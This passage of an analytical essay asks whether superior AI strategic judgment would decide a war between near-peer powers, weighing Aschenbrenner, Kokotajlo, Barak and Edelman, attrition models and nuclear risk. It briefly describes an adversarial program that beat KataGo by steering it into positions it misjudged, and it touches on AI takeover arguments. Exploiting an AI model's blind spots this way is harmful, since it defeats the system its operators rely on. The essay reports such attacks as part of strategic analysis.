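An opponent can also find moves that an AI's training never included. In 2022 and 2023 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged, although the program would lose to ordinary amateurs. A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. War lacks Go's fixed rules and fully visible board, so it should offer more such weaknesses. A near-peer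 would have good reason to look for them, but it might need many tries against the same system, and an army can update its software between battles.

People who run wargames sometimes rule out inconvenient moves. In 2002 the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy in Millennium Challenge, a very large American exercise. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, struck first with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do afterwards. Software trained on the restricted version would have had no examples of his attack.

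The players in Payne's games also knew what counted as winning, which was mostly territory. Because an extreme nuclear threat or a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed opponent could bring outright victory, last-minute escalation made sense in the game, though it would be a terrible policy for a real government. Real leaders have to decide what counts as winning, and they often disagree about it with their allies and their own generals.

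None of the published tests ran long enough for industrial production to affect the outcome. Payne's longest game lasted 40 turns, and neither side could build more weapons, recruit allies or replace its government. A simulated crisis ends when one side is decisively beaten, but a real country may keep fighting after heavy defeats, as the Soviet Union did in 1941, or give up, as France did in 1940. None of the tests score a planner on predicting which an opponent will do, a judgment Germany got wrong in 1941.

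## Would better AI judgment decide a war between near-peers?

No near-peers have fought a war in which one side's AI clearly had better strategic judgment than the other's, so the evidence consists of analogies and inferences, mostly from older wars, games and business. People who expect AI to bring decisive victories usually imagine systems far beyond anything that exists in 2026, while those who expect costly parity often imagine better versions of the planning tools that armies are already testing.

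### The Gulf War as a precedent

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the boldest case for decisive victory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, and to run billions of copies of it. He thinks those copies could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. A country that built superintelligence "a year or two or three" before its rival might then be as far ahead as the American-led coalition was of Iraq in 1991. He puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years and says it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

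That is nearly 100 to one. The two sides had about the same number of tanks, so under the square law Iraq would have needed almost ten times as many to break even. The gap between the tanks themselves was smaller, because Iraq's losses include many tanks that aircraft destroyed and others that crews abandoned. Still, if AI ever produced a lead that large, a near-peer could not make up for it with numbers.

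Better AI judgment may not decide a war against a competent opponent. In Biddle's simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi defenders with the same outdated tanks came out ahead once they dug in properly and had warning of the attack. CNAS (2021) doubted that American forces could repeat their lopsided information advantage over Iraq against China or Russia, because both are too capable to allow it.

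Aschenbrenner could answer that digging in can't make up for a large enough gap in weapons. The gap at 73 Easting was about 12 years, since the T-72 design entered service in 1973 and the American M1A1 in 1985. An army with the weapons of 1918, however skilled, could not hold off one with the weapons of 1991. His claim depends on how fast a lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons.

### From an AI lead to a weapons lead

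Suppose a new weapon takes 15 years, five for design and ten for testing, building and training. If AI made design instant, the weapon would still take ten years. Even cheap, fairly simple weapons run into delays. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks to the rapid military transformation the Pentagon wants.

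Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but he expects robots to speed up the factories too. The leader's economy might then grow by tens of percent a year and make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. This advantage would come from quantity and would take time to build. If one of two equal economies started growing at 30% a year while the other continued at 4%, the first would be 1.56 times as large after two years. The ratio would stay there if the rival then started growing at 30% too. The Allies of the First World War outbuilt Germany in aircraft by far more than that and still needed four years to win. If the rival kept growing at only 4%, the ratio would pass nine to one after ten years.

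He also suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, which would require few new weapons. Because software spreads at once, a lead of months seems most likely to matter here. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first mover's advantage in this field "significant but perishable". Whoever has the better AI first can repair its own systems and plant hidden weaknesses in the enemy's. Burdette and his co-authors at RAND expect AI to favour the defender in the long term, though they think attackers will always be able to penetrate some networks. Such an attack would have to come early, and the attacker would need to follow it up before the enemy's engineers restored their systems.

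### How long a lead must be

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, tried to work out how large a technological lead would be enough for conquest. He thought that a 30-year lead had often been too small before the Industrial Revolution but had been enough since. If AI transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

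He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to achieve complete world domination). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose everyone discovers 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that its rival lacks, a three-year lead. If discovery becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival needs less than four months to find 300 ideas. The lead required for conquest shrinks from 30 years to three, but the leader's own lead shrinks from three years to 0.3, so it still has only a tenth of what it needs.

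The leader does better if most of its progress comes from its own secret ideas. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. He also quotes a critic, Paul Christiano, who thought a major power might well pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily". So the two disagreed less about a war between states than it seemed.

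An AI model may also be much easier to steal than a stealth fighter, because a copy works exactly as the original does if the thief has enough computing power to run it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that poor security at American laboratories could cut a lead of one or two years to one or two months.

Kokotajlo also uses historical evidence in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, arguing that small European forces conquered huge regions in a few years although their technological advantage "was not huge". He warns that he is no expert and that one set of cases doesn't prove anything about AI. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec and Inca populations, and Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies. Winning those allies and seizing the enemy's rulers showed good strategic judgment. But neither empire could make steel or guns, and neither knew its enemy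 from earlier wars, whereas any near-peer today would.

### Choosing fights and deciding faster

A more modest argument is that, even without new weapons, the side with better judgment would fight only where it expected to win, correct its mistakes sooner and make each decision before the enemy could respond.

The side with better judgment can't always choose only favourable fights, because the enemy can attack something it has to defend. The United States controlled the air over Iran in 2026 and could pick its targets, but Iran fired at bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, about 170 a day. China could similarly force a fight over Taiwan by landing troops there, even if an American AI judged the odds to be poor.

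Recent wars offer stronger support for faster adaptation. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by SCSP, an American research group that studies competition with China, claims that a force able to improve its weapons and tactics overnight will crush one that takes years to buy anything. That seems right against an opponent that slow, but Russia and Ukraine have both adapted within weeks or months, and neither has crushed the other. To win this way against a near-peer, a side would have to adapt much faster than an enemy that is also using AI to adapt.

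Decision speed is the advantage that tests have measured best. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* compared three ways of building a headquarters around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), which republished the study, small staffs that kept revising their plans based on feedback produced more workable options, and faster, than larger traditional staffs. The study concluded that speed can stand in for force size. But counting options favours that conclusion, because the count leaves out the troops and munitions needed to carry them out.

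Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, compare faster decisions to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They work for Scale AI, which sells AI systems meant to speed up such decisions. A chess move takes effect at once, but a fleet 300 nautical miles away needs ten hours to arrive at 30 knots. If AI cuts a day of planning to a few seconds, the fleet arrives in 10 hours instead of 34. That could win a battle, but once planning takes only minutes, speeding it up further gains almost nothing.

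### Where judgment enters the attrition models

The attrition models show how much these advantages would matter. Better targeting raises the kill rate. A well-timed first strike destroys enemy units before they fire, and good manoeuvre lets one side fight the enemy one part at a time. Faster adaptation keeps a side's weapons ahead of the enemy's, and better planning gets more useful weapons out of the same factories.

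The value of fighting the enemy in parts follows from the square law. If N enemy units arrive in m equal groups, and the better side meets each group with all its remaining units, each fight reduces the square of that side's strength by (N/m)². All m fights together reduce it by N²/m, compared with N² if the enemy arrived all at once. With equal weapons, splitting the enemy into four therefore gives the same advantage as a fourfold lead in quality.

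The table gives an example of each advantage and the numbers the enemy would need to offset it. The sizes of the advantages are illustrative, since nobody knows what AI could achieve.

| Effect of better judgment | Enemy numbers to break even, square law | Enemy numbers to break even, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Kill rate 50% higher | 1.22 times | 1.50 times |
| Enemy split in two, each half fought in turn | 1.41 times | Equal numbers |
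| First strike destroys a third of the enemy force | 1.50 times | 1.50 times |
| Always three months ahead, if kill rates double every six months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 50% more weapons from the same industry | 1.50 times | 1.50 times |

A higher kill rate, whether from better targeting or faster adaptation, is the advantage that greater numbers offset most easily. An enemy needs only 22% more units to offset a 50% improvement. A longer lead in adaptation is harder to overcome. At the pace in the table, the 18-month lead that Scharre hopes for would make American weapons eight times as good, and an enemy would need 2.8 times as many units to offset that.

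Of these advantages, better production is the hardest for a larger enemy to overcome with numbers, because it increases one's own numbers. Under the square law, building 50% more weapons with the same industry adds as much strength as making each weapon 125% more effective. The gain takes months or years to appear, however, and a rival with twice the industry would still build more weapons.

A first strike falls in between. In the salvo model, three ships that fire first can beat four identical ships but lose to five, because a larger fleet shoots down more of the missiles. Greater numbers don't help forces that cannot defend themselves. In 1967 Egypt's parked aircraft could not protect one another, so having more of them would mainly have given Israel more to destroy.

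These advantages multiply. A side with all five would break even against 4.6 times its own numbers under the square law, and slightly more under the linear law. No near-peer is likely to outnumber it by that much. But Germany had surprise, better tactics and a divided enemy in the summer of 1941. It lacked the production, and its staff had undercounted the Soviet army. An AI that had judged both correctly might have advised against the invasion, in which case its judgment would not have produced a victory.

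### How far ahead anyone can plan

Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives the best-known argument that better judgment has limited value. The two computer scientists were writing about whether AI could seize power from humanity, but their reasoning also applies to generals. They distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, which others can check, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess until it has been carried out. They expect AI to excel at short-term work but to gain much less from long-term strategy. They also expect it to compete against people with AI engineers and advisers of their own.

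Their main reason is that the world gets harder to predict the further ahead one looks, until even the cleverest forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor each day. If errors double every five days, each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy lets a forecaster see about 17 days further ahead, so a hundredfold improvement adds only about 33 days.

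Better foresight could still matter a lot in war. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in a campaign, but 17 extra days of foresight would have more than covered the German tanks' advance to the Channel in May 1940, which took ten days. Barak and Edelman's argument counts most against plans that depend on guessing correctly for years, such as Germany's plan to win the Battle of the Atlantic by sinking ships faster than the Allies could build them.

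They also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, and heads of firms with 250 or more employees only 0.85 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If raw ability decided who led best, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 for heads of the smallest firms to 0.85 for heads of the largest. Ability seems to matter more in bigger jobs, and tests of people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

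They also argue that an AI that learns by trial and error gets a useful signal only if it reaches the end of a plan. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of 20-step plans reach the end, but only 0.6% of 100-step plans do. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again, which is impossible in a war. Armies can restart a simulation, but the AI may learn the simulator's mistakes. When the essay appeared, learning by trial and error had seen little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models to write code and solve mathematical problems, so this objection is now somewhat weaker.

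A reader of the essay raised a better objection. An AI needs to find only one far-sighted plan that works, so the essay would have to show that no such plan exists. Germany's Ardennes plan was enough to defeat France, even though Germany later lost the war.

### What no planner can know

According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and his co-authors argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. They also say that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method guarantees a quick answer in every case. An enemy can exploit these limits with decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. War on the Rocks published an early version of the idea in 2019, using the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that produce confusion.

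Suppose an army hides one missile launcher among nine perfect decoys and picks its position by lottery. A searcher with one shot has a 10% chance of hitting it, and only better sensors or more shots would raise that chance, however good the searcher's judgment. Mathematicians call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and it protects a player who is less clever than the opponent.

Real decoys are rarely perfect, and Ukraine's Hornet drones can already tell some of them from real vehicles. Real commanders also have habits that can make them predictable. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and computers solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice. More importantly, running a huge deception takes judgment too. If AI makes hiding a matter of planning, the side with the better AI might be better at both hiding and finding. The RAND team's argument shows that AI won't clear away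 the fog of war, but one side could still face much more uncertainty than the other.

The team also argues that AI will favour quantity, because robotic aircraft need no pilots, life support or regular training flights and can be stored for years. That argument depends partly on the square law, as the example of 300 fighters against 950 drones showed. They think senior officers should still set aims and let local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters doesn't know everything its forward units know, and faster software at both ends doesn't change that. They warn Washington against planning on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage".

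### Prediction and judgment

In "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier by filling in missing information from the data it has. They use "judgment" to mean deciding what matters and how much, such as how many soldiers a bridge is worth. When prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, and the enemy will attack both.

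Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that full automation suits tasks with good data and clear aims, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Automation is premature when the data are poor, and humans must stay involved when they disagree about the aim. Strategy usually has poor data and disputed aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring uncertainty and friction more often than fast robotic victories. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) extends the argument to the institutions that AI needs to work well, which businesses usually have but armies at war often lack.

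Part of the dispute is over the word "judgment". Strategic judgment includes guessing what the enemy will do, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would count as prediction. An AI that had foreseen how many divisions the Soviet Union could raise would have improved Germany's strategy without changing its aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strongest on choosing aims and deciding when to stop fighting. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people remain responsible for those decisions however fast the software runs. An army that takes this seriously will sometimes wait for a human decision, which gives an enemy that doesn't a small advantage in speed.

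### Why drawn games of chess are a weak guide

Strong chess programs usually draw against each other, so one might expect two armies with superhuman planners to do the same. Even a better program often draws. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew 839.

But draws come largely from the rules. In Go, White usually gets a head start that includes half a point, so even two equally skilled programs always produce a winner. In chess, a losing player can escape with a draw if the position repeats three times or if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. War has no such rules. The Western Front looked drawn in 1917, but Germany collapsed the following year. The Korean front hardly moved for the last two years of that war, but the fighting continued until both sides signed an armistice.

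War between near-peers also differs from chess, in which both players start with the same pieces on an unchanging board that they can see in full. Near-peers start with different armies, allies and coastlines, and during the war they build new weapons, hide some of them and invent new kinds. Under Lanchester's square law with replacements, a small difference in production creates a gap in forces that grows until one side wins, even if both command equally well.

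Chess is more useful as evidence about people working with machines. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If planning a war were like chess, the AI-assisted humans they describe would eventually lose to an AI on its own. Barak and Edelman reply that war is much less predictable than chess, which is also why the draws are such weak evidence about war.

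### If only one side has the better AI

A side with clearly better AI would probably win more of the early battles. Its best chance of winning the war would be at sea or in the air, where one well-aimed salvo can destroy forces that take years to replace. Its chances would be worse on land against a large army that has room to retreat and reserves to call up.

The other side could reduce the advantage without an equally good AI by attacking the data, networks and computers the better AI depends on. CSIS describes this as China's strategy against American headquarters, using cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. CNAS recommended that American forces prepare to fight under such attacks and aim for "degradation dominance", the ability to fight better than the enemy when everybody's systems work badly. *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, notes that a headquarters with fewer people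 is easier to hide but may cope less well when something fails. In Air Force tests, the best software far outscored human planners, but an officer who took part called its output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

The result would also depend on what the winner wanted. A better AI might be most useful for finding terms the loser would accept before the lead ran out, as Bismarck did with Austria in 1866. Aschenbrenner's kind of victory, in which the loser has no say, requires a lead that lasts, despite theft and imitation, until the winner has built new weapons in large numbers.

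### If both sides have similar AI

If both sides had similar AI, neither would have better judgment, and the advantage would go to the side with more factories, better positions or more committed allies. AI would help that side use these strengths. The RAND team's advice about mass and deception seems most useful in this situation. Improvements on one side would reach the other within months, as fibre-optic drones did, so each would cost money without giving either side a lasting lead.

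Similar judgment doesn't guarantee a stalemate, though. In the salvo model, two identical fleets get opposite results depending on who fires first. SCSP thinks that sensors that see everything favour the defender but raise the risk that one side strikes first for fear of losing its forces. If both planners recommend striking first, neither government has much time to negotiate. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, adds that attacks on military AI could cause escalation, partly because the victim may struggle to tell who is responsible.

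Good AI planners on both sides might also predict that one side would lose and recommend that it make concessions before the war starts. That requires each government to believe its AI and to trust the other's promises. The language models in Payne's crisis games never chose to concede anything, which gives some reason to doubt that AI planners would recommend concessions.

### If the loser has nuclear weapons

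Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got away. He sees an early sign in Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped 99% of some 300 missiles, by his count. But many of these were slow drones, and Iran had given plenty of warning.

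Stopping 99% of 300 weapons lets three through, which would be a catastrophe if they carried nuclear warheads. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them and defences stopped 90% of the rest, about three would still land. To have nearly a nine-in-ten chance that none landed, the attacker would have to destroy 99% and then have a 98% chance of stopping each of the remaining six. This assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. Many might land if the enemy had one hidden submarine or one trick that beat the interceptors. The attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand, and an AI might give it a high chance of success for the wrong reasons.

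A nuclear state that was losing a conventional war could also threaten to use its nuclear weapons before its army collapsed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that using AI does not in itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use, which depends on the target, the damage and the number of dead. The paper also considers nuclear weapons as a countermeasure to military AI, since a nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. A side facing defeat by superior AI would therefore have another reason to consider using them.

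The lead itself could be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year might attack or sabotage its rival while it still could. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) discusses the fear that advanced AI could yield "wonder weapons" and argues that the United States and China both want to avoid a war by miscalculation. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

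Nuclear weapons do more to limit how far a victory can go than to decide who wins the battles. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using theirs, and Ukraine held part of Russia's Kursk region for seven months without a nuclear response. A country with better AI judgment could therefore still win an island, a sea lane or a favourable peace from a nuclear-armed near-peer. To end that rival's ability to fight, it would have to trust its estimate of how many of the rival's warheads would get through.
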